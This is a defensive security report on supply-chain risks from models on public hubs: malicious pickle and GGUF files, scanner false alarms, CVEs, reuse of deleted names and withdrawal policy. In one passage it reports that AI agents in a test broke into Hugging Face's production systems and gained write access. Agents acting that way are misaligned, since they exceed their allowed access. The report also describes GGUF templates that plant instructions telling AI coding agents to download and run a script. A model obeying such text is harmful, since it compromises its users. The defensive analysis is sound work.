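Scanners also miss some malicious models. In early 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models that had apparently been on Hugging Face for more than eight months without a warning, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The models' creator had packed the files in an unusual way. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two scanners found no problem with one of the models, and the third apparently didn't recognise the file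 as a pickle. Hugging Face removed the models and improved its scanner. The files would have given an outsider control of the user's machine, but they looked more like a trial of a new technique than an attack on particular users.

Other attacks don't depend on the model's weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page that came with a Python script for installing password-stealing software. The page told users to run the script, so the attack needed no flaw in any model file or loader. The repository reached about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers are suspected of inflating the number. In November, an attacker uploaded a supposed model that contained no weights, and Hugging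 Face showed no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The company should therefore read any script in a repository before running it, even if a scan of the weights finds no problems.

### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues investigated what happens to models after a scanner flags them, using the 16,977 models listed in Insights DB in January 2026. The database covers three kinds of threat: code that runs while a file loads, code that runs while the model computes, and changes to the architecture that hide a backdoor. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names, and looked for derived models in Hugging Face's metadata and for applications on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting demonstrations.

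| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Code that produces software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| As parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One of these models is a multilingual sentiment classifier that does much the same job as the company's classifier. It is lxyuan's distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, which the researchers shorten to distilbert-student. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared 594 times in 449 repositories and in 82 applications on Spaces. Activepieces, a tool for automating office work, uses it in a plugin and publishes container images built from the same code.

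Other people had fine-tuned distilbert-student into 24 more models. Only four of these had moved from the older .bin format to safetensors. The scanners had not examined most of the 24, so a company running one would probably have found no warning under that model's name. Together the 24 had 11,925 downloads, about half the total for all 419 derived models.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have spread to the fine-tuned models. That is possible, but a .bin file is weak evidence of it. When someone saves a fine-tuned model, the software normally writes a new file from the weights in memory, without any extra code from the parent's file. The person who did the fine-tuning is more exposed, because they had to load the parent's file first.

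#### How developers load flagged models

The researchers also studied the code around the models' names in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. For each file, they built a graph of how the model's name moves through the program, then searched the graphs for patterns that recur in many projects. After they removed patterns contained in larger ones, 195 remained.

In the simplest patterns, the program passes the name straight to a loading function. In others, the name first goes through a variable or a helper function, or an if-statement controls whether the model loads. Nguyen and colleagues found no pattern in which the program checked a hash or signature. The if-statements tested practical conditions, such as whether the machine already had a copy.

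This method finds only recurring code structures, so it would miss hash checks if a handful of the 817 repositories each did them differently. A company may also verify a model once, when it first brings the model into its systems, and then load the approved copy with ordinary code. The result is therefore good evidence that checks next to the loading call are rare, but weaker evidence about what happens before that call.

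The researchers then asked whether developers load the flagged models in a way that exposes them to the reported flaw. They examined five libraries, found 554 relevant loading paths and judged 553 of them unsafe. In 533 of the unsafe paths, code could run while the file loads. The developer had used a function the researchers classed as having no safeguard in 272 of these, and had omitted or disabled an available safeguard in the other 261. In the remaining 20 unsafe paths, code could run while the model computes. Separately, 48 paths had trust_remote_code turned on.

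The researchers count calls that omit the safe setting as unsafe, even though recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle by default and recent versions of Transformers prefer safetensors. The same line of code can therefore be dangerous on the company's 2021 server and much safer on a new one, so you can't tell from the source code alone which of the 553 paths an attacker could use.

#### Problems with the headline numbers

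The most frequently mentioned model on the list is a tiny one Hugging Face made to test its own software. It accounts for 976 of the 21,313 occurrences and appears in 350 repositories, mostly in automated tests. The list also includes Ultralytics' official release of YOLO11. An official release of a popular model is far more likely to be listed because of its file format or a risky function than because someone meant to attack its users.

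The data from Nguyen and colleagues doesn't confirm that all 16,977 models are malicious, although they call them "confirmed malicious artifacts" at one point. Elsewhere they more carefully refer to potential exposure. They acknowledge that a model's name in source code doesn't prove that anyone loads the model, and that automatic labels can be wrong.

The counts are too low in other respects, because the search missed private code, models from other hubs, models whose names the code builds at runtime, and derived models whose publishers declared no parent. The study shows that thousands of projects refer to models that a scanner flags as risky, and that their developers seldom check the files when loading them. How many of those projects load a harmful file is unknown.

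### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

By contrast, a November 2026 scan found five malicious repositories among all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). Several news stories are based on this report, which comes from Malspark, a security project that also offers a free scanner.

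All five repositories contained GGUF files. In two of them, from an account called Mir2k, a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer came after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders never read. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model's replies began with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program. The other three, from an account called timdedid, had templates with hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

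The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads. Faisal (2026) notes in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the counters record downloads, not people. The two Mir2k models made up 1,946 of the downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies of these two models from before 26 November lacked the template that triggers the attack. The number of infected computers may therefore be far smaller than the title suggests.

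By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library under another name. Its SHA-256 hash matched that of a malicious file in the original report. A search for the hash found this copy, which a search for the model's name on Hugging Face would have missed.

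#### Why the counts differ so much

The scan was narrower than the figure of 3.27 million repositories suggests. Faisal reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. Both attacks depend on features of that format, and the scan apparently would not have counted a malicious pickle file. Five is about 22 per million repositories with GGUF files, compared with about 1.5 per million repositories overall.

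Other counts use different definitions. *AI Shield Daily* (2026) relays a larger count from Protect AI, about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, which includes issues that are merely suspicious. An audit called *Canary* examined only GGUF chat templates but defined harm broadly, counting templates that insert hidden instructions or suppress content without running any code. The claim that it raised no false alarms comes from the auditors themselves. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a JFrog count of repositories that led visitors to malware on other sites. Some of the repositories were empty.

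| Source | What counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Shield Daily | Models with unsafe or suspicious issues in Protect AI's scans | About 51,700 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Models in Protect AI's database in January 2026 | 16,977 |
| TechRadar | Model repositories in one campaign to spread malware | At least 201 |
| *Canary* | GGUF templates that change a model's behaviour, among 185,000 models | 24 |
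| Düzgün | Repositories with malicious GGUF files, online in late November 2026 | 5 |

A scan on one day also misses everything the hub has already taken down, while a database keeps collecting entries. Hugging Face disabled 13 malicious repositories from a single attacker on 24 November, two days before Malspark's scan. On 31 October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) had reported a wave of fake Qwen2 models, including a popular one that contained no neural network and mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

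The 16,977 files could be dangerous under some conditions, while the five are instances of two attacks in one format that were online on a particular day. Neither source gives the number of models on Hugging Face that would harm an ordinary user. The November scan is irrelevant to the company's classifier, which is a pickle file. It matters more to someone who has recently downloaded an "uncensored" GGUF model from an unfamiliar account.

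### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose a hub has a million models, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner that detects 95% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would raise 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

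share of alerts that are real = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 alerts are false, even though the scanner classifies about 99.5% of models correctly. If 10,000 of the million models were malicious, about two thirds of the same scanner's alerts would be real. The share of real alerts depends as much on how common malicious models are as on the quality of the scanner.

A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first scanner and its errors are independent of the first scanner's. Both scanners would then flag about 90 malicious models and 25 harmless ones, so about 78% of the models flagged by both would be malicious. But two pickle scanners may use similar lists of dangerous functions and therefore make similar mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative.

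In this calculation, an alert raises the chance that a random model is malicious from one in 10,000 to nearly one in 50. That justifies an hour of someone's time if the company uses the model. That person can look at which function triggered the alert, check whether the installed loader would run it, and compare the file with a copy from the original publisher. Meanwhile, the company should load the file only on an isolated test machine.

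A clean result lowers the chance to about one in 200,000 in this example, but only for the kind of attack that the scanner detects 95% of the time. For a new technique, the detection rate may be close to zero, as it was for the two PyTorch models in 2025. Faisal reports that in the researcher's tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners also failed to flag the Mir2k files. These cases show that scanners miss some malicious files, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate. That would require running the scanners on a large collection of models whose true status is known.

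Nor does a pickle scanner look for a backdoor in the weights. The numbers in a backdoored model look like any other numbers.

### Whether a model can have a CVE number

Security teams and most of their tools rely on CVE numbers to identify known flaws. People disagree about whether models should have CVE numbers.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It sorts the proposals for model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software around the model, tampering with weights or data on their way to the user, and normal statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or giving wrong answers to altered inputs. NVIDIA argues that a CVE makes sense for the first group, but should be assigned to the software.

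The company's pickle file supports this side. Converting the weights to safetensors removes the danger without changing the weights, so the flaw can't have been in them. NVIDIA also compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed. The fault lies with the application that let a stranger send the query. Attackers can fool or copy any model if they have unlimited access to it, so assigning a number to one model would add nothing to what everyone knows about all of them. Since nobody can patch such behaviour, listing it would make the flaws that users can fix harder to find.

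NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberate backdoors, because poisoning the training data produces a specific, repeatable defect in a specific file. It accepts that such a file may deserve a vulnerability number, but would usually prefer to address the problem by checking where the data and files came from.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning did get CVE numbers. They present this as a thought experiment, not a proposal.

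The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws with a CVE number. When a federal rule tells agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners similarly identify a product and its version, then look up the CVE numbers. If a weakness in a model has no number, the people who run the model may never hear of it, even if researchers have published a dozen papers on it.

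Spring and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody can patch a model's behaviour. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, an old hash algorithm. A patch couldn't repair the algorithm, so users had to replace it, but they could still use the CVE number to identify which products needed attention. An old model with a serious flaw in its weights is in much the same position.

Both arguments are stronger for some flaws than for others. CERT/CC warned in a 2020 note, VU#425163, that attackers can fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The warning is correct, but it covers nearly every modern classifier, including the company's, and gives the company nothing to act on, as NVIDIA argues. Still, tests by Qin and colleagues showed that some models are weaker than others, which a company choosing between two classifiers would want to know.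 NVIDIA's advice to put defences in the application is also useful only to a company that has heard about the problem.

#### What the rules allow

The CVE Program leaves most decisions about what counts as a vulnerability to the organisations that assign CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues quote the rules that applied in 2020, which did not strictly define a vulnerability. The assigning organisation had to treat an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, and was supposed to do so if the organisation itself decided that the issue violated the product's security policy. It could decide freely on any other report of a harmful effect. Version 4.0 of the rules, from 2024, adds that the type of technology must not be the only basis for the decision, and lists AI and machine learning among the examples.

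These rules do not exclude models. But an unmaintained model has no owner to ask for a number, so one is assigned only if another organisation takes an interest.

Two CVEs involve models but belong to the software around them, which fits NVIDIA's view. CVE-2019-20634 concerns a Proofpoint email filter. The filter's scores were visible in message headers, which let outsiders train a copy of its classifier and use the copy to write emails that would get through. CVE-2024-34359 is the flaw in llama-cpp-python that let a chat template run code. The malicious template is in the model file, but the CVE was assigned to the library, and upgrading the library solves the problem.

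The two sides nearly agree about backdoored files, and the harder question is what the CVE record should contain. These records normally list affected versions, but model names and version numbers are too unreliable to identify the affected files, so the record would need the hash of each one. It should also list derived models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable records of this kind, with links from a flawed model to its fine-tunes, so that a warning about the original could reach people who use the fine-tunes.

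For now, the company should search the CVE lists for its libraries and expect to find little under the names of its models.

### What a missing entry shows

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection of reports on flaws in AI models, datasets and systems. It covers bias and unreliable performance as well as security, and accepts flaws that fall outside the CVE system. One of its earliest entries describes gender bias in how bert-base-uncased completes sentences about occupations. The company's classifier descends from that model, so someone who searched only for the classifier's name would miss the entry. The bias may or may not affect how the classifier sorts customer messages, which the company can test with pairs of messages that differ only in a name or a pronoun.

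Databases like this depend on people who examine models and report what they find, and popular models get most of that attention. A fine-tune with an empty model card and a few hundred downloads may have a serious flaw that nobody has looked for.

A missing database entry is only weak evidence that a model is safe. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 of 1,000 old models have a serious flaw in their weights and that the databases list 20 of those 100. If the company finds no entry for its model, the model is one of the other 980, of which 80 have the flaw. The chance that it has the flaw has fallen from 10% to about 8%.

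If the databases listed 90 of the 100, the chance would fall to about 1%. Well-known libraries such as PyTorch are probably closer to this case, because many researchers look for flaws in them and the developers publish advisories. Finding no advisory for the current version of such a library is therefore fairly reassuring, whereas a lack of reports about an obscure model's weights mostly reflects how few people have examined them.

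The same search can also return a different result a month later. Someone who looked up the two Mir2k models on 25 November would have found no warning, although both files already contained the malicious program. The company should repeat the search at every 90-day review and set up alerts for its main libraries to cover the time between reviews. If a hidden flaw in the classifier or the reply model could cause serious harm, the company also has to test that model directly, because the lists include only flaws that someone has reported.

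## How model hubs handle unsafe, renamed and deleted models

Suppose the company tests the classifier, finds a backdoor and reports it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could label the model as unsafe or block downloads, and the publisher could delete it. Other programs that request the classifier by name will either stop with an error or keep loading the flawed file, depending on what Hugging Face and the publisher choose.

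### What a program receives

The table shows what happens on Hugging Face when a program requests a model that isn't already in its cache.

| Status of the model | What a visitor sees | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | A warning next to the file | The file |
| Gated | A request to log in and accept conditions | The file, if the program has an approved user's access token; otherwise an error |
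| Private | A "not found" page | A "not found" error |
| Disabled | A notice that access is disabled | An error |
| Renamed or transferred | The model's page at its new address | The file from the new address |
| Deleted | A "not found" page | A "not found" error, unless somebody has reused the name |

A flag gives the least protection, because a program that downloads a file by name doesn't open the page with the warning. Hugging Face's Python library can return a repository's scan status, so a company that downloads models could have its download script check that status first. Since most alerts may be false, the script should hold a flagged model until someone has reviewed it.

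Publishers mostly use gating to enforce licence terms or to see who uses a model. If a publisher gates a model that used to be open, old programs without an access token can no longer download it. Gating also gives the publisher users' email addresses, which it could use to warn them about a flaw.

Hugging Face can disable a repository, which blocks downloads for everyone. It disabled the 13 malicious repositories of 24 November 2026 within a day. But within five hours of uploading the first malicious model, the attacker had renamed the account and uploaded another, according to ThreatRoundup. The account's internal ID stayed the same, so it identified the owner more reliably than the name did.

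Owners can delete their models. The forum announcement *[New] You can now delete a model from the website!* warned them that they could not undo this. In an organisation's account, any member with write access can delete a model, and Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains how to do so from a script, so one mistake could remove a model that thousands of programs request. Owners need help from Hugging Face's support staff to delete or rename a model that has a DOI, a permanent identifier for citing it in research.

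### Renamed models and redirects

Owners can rename a model or move it to another account they control, if the permissions in Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* allow it. The old address then redirects to the new one, so existing programs should keep working.

The rules are less clear when an organisation changes its name, which changes the address of all its published models. In the forum thread *How to change your username*, a user who searched the documentation in mid-2026 found a promise of redirects for single repositories but not for organisations. Someone else had asked about this in June 2026, and Hugging Face had not answered.

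A redirect that works in a browser may also fail in a program. The same user describes a 2022 case in which a model's old address worked in a browser and in Git, but Transformers could not load the model from it. Hugging Face merged a fix for a related redirect problem in August 2022. The company's server runs a 2021 version of Transformers, so it may not be able to load some renamed models.

In 2021 the classifier's name did not include an owner, but its full name is now distilbert/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english. If the company's program still requests the short name, it depends on Hugging Face to connect that name to the full one. This risk is small because Hugging Face published the model and has good reason to keep the old name working. With a model from a small publisher, the company would also depend on what happens to the publisher's account.

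### How a stranger could take over a deleted name

In *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025), Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit abandoned names on Hugging Face. Most models there are identified by an account name and a model name. When someone deleted an account, its name became available again. Anyone could then register it and upload a model with the same name as one of the old ones, recreating the original address.

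How noticeable this is depends on what the owner did before deleting the account. Suppose a firm called ExampleLab publishes a model called triage.

If ExampleLab deletes its account, every program that needs to download ExampleLab/triage stops with an error. Developers may notice and change the name in their code. If they don't, and a stranger later registers ExampleLab and uploads a model called triage, the programs start working again but load the stranger's files.

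If a larger firm buys ExampleLab, it may move the model to its own account before anyone deletes ExampleLab's account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for ExampleLab/triage to the new address, so existing code keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger later registers the deleted account's name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and programs using the old address receive the stranger's model without interruption.

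The stranger's model could contain malicious code, or it could be a working copy of the original with a backdoor.

#### The tests on Google's and Microsoft's services

Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, has a catalogue called Model Garden from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models. A green tick marks models that Google has verified can be deployed. Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogue for models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts and found several that were still marked as verified.

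They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own model under the original model's name. Their model contained code that connected the machine running it to a server they controlled. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to the container running the model, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

The researchers repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, with another abandoned name. The code ran there too, with the permissions of the endpoint, the network service that answers requests to the model. An attacker could have used these permissions to get into the customer's other Azure systems. After the tests, they removed the malicious code from both models.

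Kaggle also offered several models whose Hugging Face names could be reused, although the researchers don't describe a test there. Customers of all these services could receive a malicious model without visiting Hugging Face.

Researchers searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of repositories, some of them well-known projects, that referred to models with reusable names. In some projects the name was a default setting, which a user might never see. The researchers also found such names in model cards, documentation and example notebooks.

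The tests are convincing evidence that the attack worked on two large commercial services. They don't show how often anyone has used it, and the researchers report no victims. The figure of "thousands" is hard to interpret, because a name in a public repository may appear in code that nobody runs any more.

#### What the companies did

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, about seven months before they published it. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose author accounts no longer exist, and prevents customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither they nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports any changes other than Google's.

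A daily scan that checks only whether the author's account exists may miss an attacker who registers a deleted account's name before the next scan. Google could prevent this by recording the account's internal ID, or the model's commit hash, when it verifies a model, so that a new account with an old name would fail the check.

Hugging Face does not appear to have changed its rule on deleted names. In September 2025 the researchers wrote that the risk still existed after they had discussed it with the companies. In mid-2026 the user who searched the documentation guessed that Hugging Face might refuse a name because it holds back some deleted ones. A company that uses models from Hugging Face should assume that strangers can still register deleted names.

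GitHub has stricter rules for some repositories. If an owner deletes or renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the full names of the account's popular repositories, including any that people copied more than 100 times in the previous week. A stranger can register the old account name but can't reuse the retired repository names. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, GitHub also doesn't redirect calls to an action (a reusable automation script) in a renamed repository, so the calling program gets a "repository not found" error. The error is inconvenient, but it forces developers to update the name while the original owner can still help them.

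Hugging Face could adopt GitHub's rule for models above some number of downloads. The rule would block a few names that new users might want, but protecting programs that still request the old model seems worth that small inconvenience.

#### Checking the company's own names

Until then, the company can check the names in its inventory itself:

1. Open the address of each model exactly as it appears in the code, and note whether it loads directly, redirects or returns an error.
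2. If it redirects or returns an error, check whether the account in the old name still exists.
3. If the account is gone, replace the name in the code at once, even if the program works.
4. If the address loads directly, compare the files' hashes with those in the inventory, because a stranger may already have taken over the name.

Programs that pin a full commit hash are much safer, because the stranger's repository won't contain that commit unless the stranger copied the original history.

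### Events at Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents obtained write permissions, so this finding depends on how complete Hugging Face's records are.

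NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need NVIDIA's chips. He suggested that NVIDIA could help improve safety and model evaluation, but announced no new rules on flagging, renaming or deleting models.

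NVIDIA does not yet own Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulators' approval. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites unnamed sources who say the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The company should therefore check the hub's rules again once the deal closes.

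### What happened when Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared

Namespace reuse is dangerous because an old name can start working again, but names that stop working also cause problems. Many image-generation programs had the address runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 written into their code, and that address stopped working when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was removed in August 2024.

A team with the model in its cache might not have noticed the removal until months later, when it added a second server or cleared a full disk and had to download the model again. The team couldn't tell from the "not found" error who had removed the model, why, or whether it was coming back.

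Dhruv Nair's advice to name another repository got programs running again, but users had to trust whoever had uploaded the copy. Users who still had the original files or a record of their hashes could check that the copy was identical, but those with only the old name could not.

The removal did little to stop people from using the model, because copies and fine-tuned versions were still available. It also left no page at the old address to tell users about the concerns over the training data.

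Nobody else can upload a different model at the old address as long as Runway, the company that had hosted the model, keeps the account name runwayml. If Runway gave up the name under the rule that Saraf and Balassiano describe, whoever registered it next could supply a different model to all the programs that still request the old one.

### How package registries withdraw software

The main registries for ordinary software have more ways to withdraw a release than model hubs do. One reason is a 2016 incident in which a developer removed left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm. Thousands of projects that depended on it, directly or indirectly, stopped building. npm restored the package and then restricted removal. An owner can now remove a package only if no other package depends on it. After the first 72 hours, the package must also have few downloads and a single owner.

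For everything else, npm recommends deprecation. The owner writes a short message, which might name a replacement, and npm displays it whenever someone installs the package. The files stay available, so projects that depend on the package keep working. Developers see the warning in their terminal, whereas they see a notice on a model card only if they open the page.

PyPI, the Python package registry, lets owners "yank" a release. Installers then skip that release unless the user asks for that exact version, in which case they install it and show a warning with the owner's reason. New users therefore avoid the flawed release, and old projects can still reproduce their results. PyPI is a poor example for handling deleted projects, because it lets strangers register their names, and attackers have used this to distribute malicious packages.

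Yanking would suit models quite well. If the classifier's publisher yanked the 2021 revision, a program that requested the latest version would get a newer one or an error. A program pinned to the 2021 commit would still receive it, but would log a warning. Hugging Face would have to add support for yanking to its download software, and servers running older versions would not log the warning.

#### Marking a model as unmaintained

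Hugging Face has no standard field for "no longer maintained". Other services vary:

| Service | Way to mark something as old or unmaintained | Effect on a program |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Link to a newer version; free text on the card | None |
| Microsoft's model catalogue | Stages such as legacy, deprecated and retired | New deployments stop at the deprecated stage, and requests fail at retirement |
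| npm | Deprecation message | Warning during installation |
| PyPI | Archived status for a project; yanking for a release | Installers skip yanked releases |

Kaggle, Ollama and Alibaba's ModelScope don't appear to have a standard field either, and it is unclear whether they reserve the names of deleted accounts. Their programs request models by name much as Hugging Face's do, so models from these hubs should get the same checks.

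Publishers who abandon their models often won't fill in a maintenance-status field, so a hub could set it for them after, say, two years without a reply to any reported defect. The hub would sometimes mark a finished model as unmaintained even though its publisher is still attentive, so the publisher should be able to clear the mark by replying.

None of these hubs is known to notify everyone who has downloaded a model when it turns out to be unsafe. This would be difficult because people can download most public models on Hugging Face without an account. Package registries have the same problem, but audit tools that check installed packages for known vulnerabilities largely make up for it. A signed list of withdrawn models' hashes could let users check their models in a similar way.

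### Deleting a model or leaving a warning in its place

When a model turns out to be unsafe, it is nearly always safer for the hub to block the files and leave a permanent page explaining why than to delete the repository. Both stop new downloads from that address, but the page also lets people who already have the model learn about the problem, and it prevents anyone else from taking the name.

In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board, but left its page up with a notice and the discussion about the model.

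Another reason to keep the files available is that researchers may need the exact model to check a published result or study the flaw. How available the files should be depends on the flaw. If a classifier is biased or easy to fool, the hub could treat it like a yanked release and still supply it to anyone who requests that exact revision. If a file runs malicious code when it loads, the hub should block public downloads and give copies to researchers on request.

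Investigators need at least the file hashes, the upload dates and the account's earlier names. The malicious copy in Ollama's library was found through a hash. If attackers can delete their repositories before anyone examines them, this evidence may be lost, so the hub should keep its own record of it even if the owner deletes the page.

Publishers have the strongest case for deletion. They may have uploaded a model by mistake, lost a legal dispute over it, or discovered that it reproduces people's private data. A permanent public warning can also be unfair, particularly if it rests on a scanner's false alarm. A hub could address most of these concerns by removing the files and the text on the card while keeping the model's name, the hashes, a date and a brief reason. If the name identifies a private person who wants it gone, the hub can hide the page and still stop anyone else from registering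 the name. Someone should review each warning before it becomes permanent, and the publisher should be able to reply.

A publisher can't fully recall an open model. The classifier's Apache 2.0 licence lets other people keep and redistribute their copies, so deleting the original mainly removes the best-known place to publish a warning.

The company can't decide which of these policies a hub adopts, but it can depend less on the hub. Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and checking important models, then copying them to storage that the company controls. The copy should include the model card, the licence and the hashes, in case the original page disappears. After that, a deletion or a stranger's upload on the hub can't affect the company's servers. But the servers also won't get an error if Hugging Face disables the model, so whoever reviews the classifier every 90 days has to check whether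 it is still available on the hub.

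## Deciding whether to repair, replace or retire a model

The company has to end each review of the classifier by deciding whether to keep the model unchanged, repair it, replace it or stop using it.

### A decision procedure

The model's owner should first check whether anyone still needs the model. If it was only for a trial that has ended, the company can retire it straight away. Otherwise, the owner answers four questions:

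1. **Where is the flaw?** It may be in the loader, the file or the weights. If the company knows of no flaw but nobody maintains the model, the owner should plan for one in the weights, because no upgrade will fix it.
2. **Who can reach the model?** To attack the loader or the file, someone has to control what the server loads. To exploit a flaw in the weights, it is enough to send the model input.
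3. **What can the model affect?** This includes decisions that depend on its answers, and everything that the program running it has permission to read or change.
4. **Is there a supported successor?** It has to do the same job, and its publisher has to have promised fixes for a stated period.

The company should fix flaws in the loader or the file regardless of the other answers, because these repairs usually take little work and leave the weights unchanged. For a flaw in the weights, the decision depends more on the other answers. If strangers can send the model input and a wrong output could do serious harm, the company should replace the model. If there is no successor and no repair that the company can test, it should retire the model. If only trusted staff use the model and a person checks each output, the company can keep it under restrictions until the next review.

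The table applies the questions to the company's three models, with some invented details.

| | Classifier | Model with its own Python code | Reply model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Old libraries and a pickle file | Runs only on Transformers 4 | Possible backdoor in the weights |
| Who can send input | Anyone who writes to the company | Five employees | Customers |
| What it can affect | Which team reads a message | Labels on internal documents | What customers read |
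| Supported successor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decision | Upgrade and convert now, then replace | Keep in its own container and update its code | Have a person approve every draft, then replace |

These answers determine what to do, and the company can use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to decide how soon to do it. CERT/CC's *Using SSVC* gives an example for organisations that run software. The priority is "scheduled", meaning the next regular maintenance, if a public demonstration of an attack exists, access to the system is controlled, attackers can't automate the attack and the impact on people is medium. The reply model might fit this description if only signed-in customers can write to it. If the company opened it to the public, the owner would have to reassess the priority.

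The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has its own version, *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, which also considers how much control an attacker would gain, how much the organisation's work depends on the system, and the effect on public well-being. It assigns each flaw one of four decisions, from "Track" to "Act", and CISA recommends fixing "Act" flaws as soon as possible.

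### When keeping an old model is reasonable

Researchers who want to reproduce a published result need the exact model that produced it, since a repaired model might give different answers. They may also need the old libraries, because results can depend on the software version. Keeping both is reasonable if the model runs on a machine with no network connection and no credentials, gets its input from a fixed dataset, and no other system acts automatically on its output. The arrangement should have an owner and an end date, and it should end early if someone wants to connect the model to a live service.

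ETSI says its AI security specification is not designed for academics who create and test systems only for research and will not deploy them. Such systems can still be unsafe, because a malicious pickle file could delete the research data even on an isolated machine.

A company may also keep an old model for a while to compare it with a new one or to explain past decisions. Years of use without complaints are a weaker reason to keep a model, because a backdoor has no effect until somebody uses the trigger.

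### What each option leaves unsolved

| Option | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the loader | Fixes known flaws in the library | Flaws in the weights; old models that stop working |
| Convert the file | Removes the risk of code in the weights file | Flaws in the weights; bundled code; old copies of the file |
| Restrict network access and permissions | Limits what malicious code can do | Wrong answers |
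| Filter inputs and outputs | Stops some known attacks | New attacks; false alarms |
| Retrain or edit the weights | May remove a particular flaw | Flaws nobody tested for; derived models |
| Replace the model | Removes the old model's flaws from the service | The new model's own flaws; changed answers |
| Retire the model | Ends its use in the company | Other people's copies; the work the model did |

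Converting a pickle file requires loading it, so the company should do the conversion in isolation:

1. Copy the file to a temporary machine with no network connection, credentials or other data.
2. Load it with a current version of PyTorch and the weights_only setting on, then save the arrays as safetensors.
3. Check that both files contain the same arrays, with identical names, shapes, number types and values.
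4. Run both copies on the same test messages with the same library versions, and compare the scores.
5. Take only the safetensors file off the machine, record its hash and wipe the machine.

Comparing the arrays is the stronger check, since two sets of weights could produce the same output on every test message and still differ. Comparing the outputs can reveal a mistake elsewhere, such as a missing tokenizer file. If loading fails because the file refers to a function outside the approved list, someone should find out why the function is there before turning the setting off. The company should upgrade the loader separately, or it won't know which change caused a difference in the scores.

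Once the model is stored locally, the classifier's server needs to receive messages and return labels, but it doesn't need outgoing internet access or permission to change the model's files. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the download in CVE-2026-4372. It wouldn't stop someone from using a backdoor to send an angry complaint to the wrong team, because the server can still return the wrong label.

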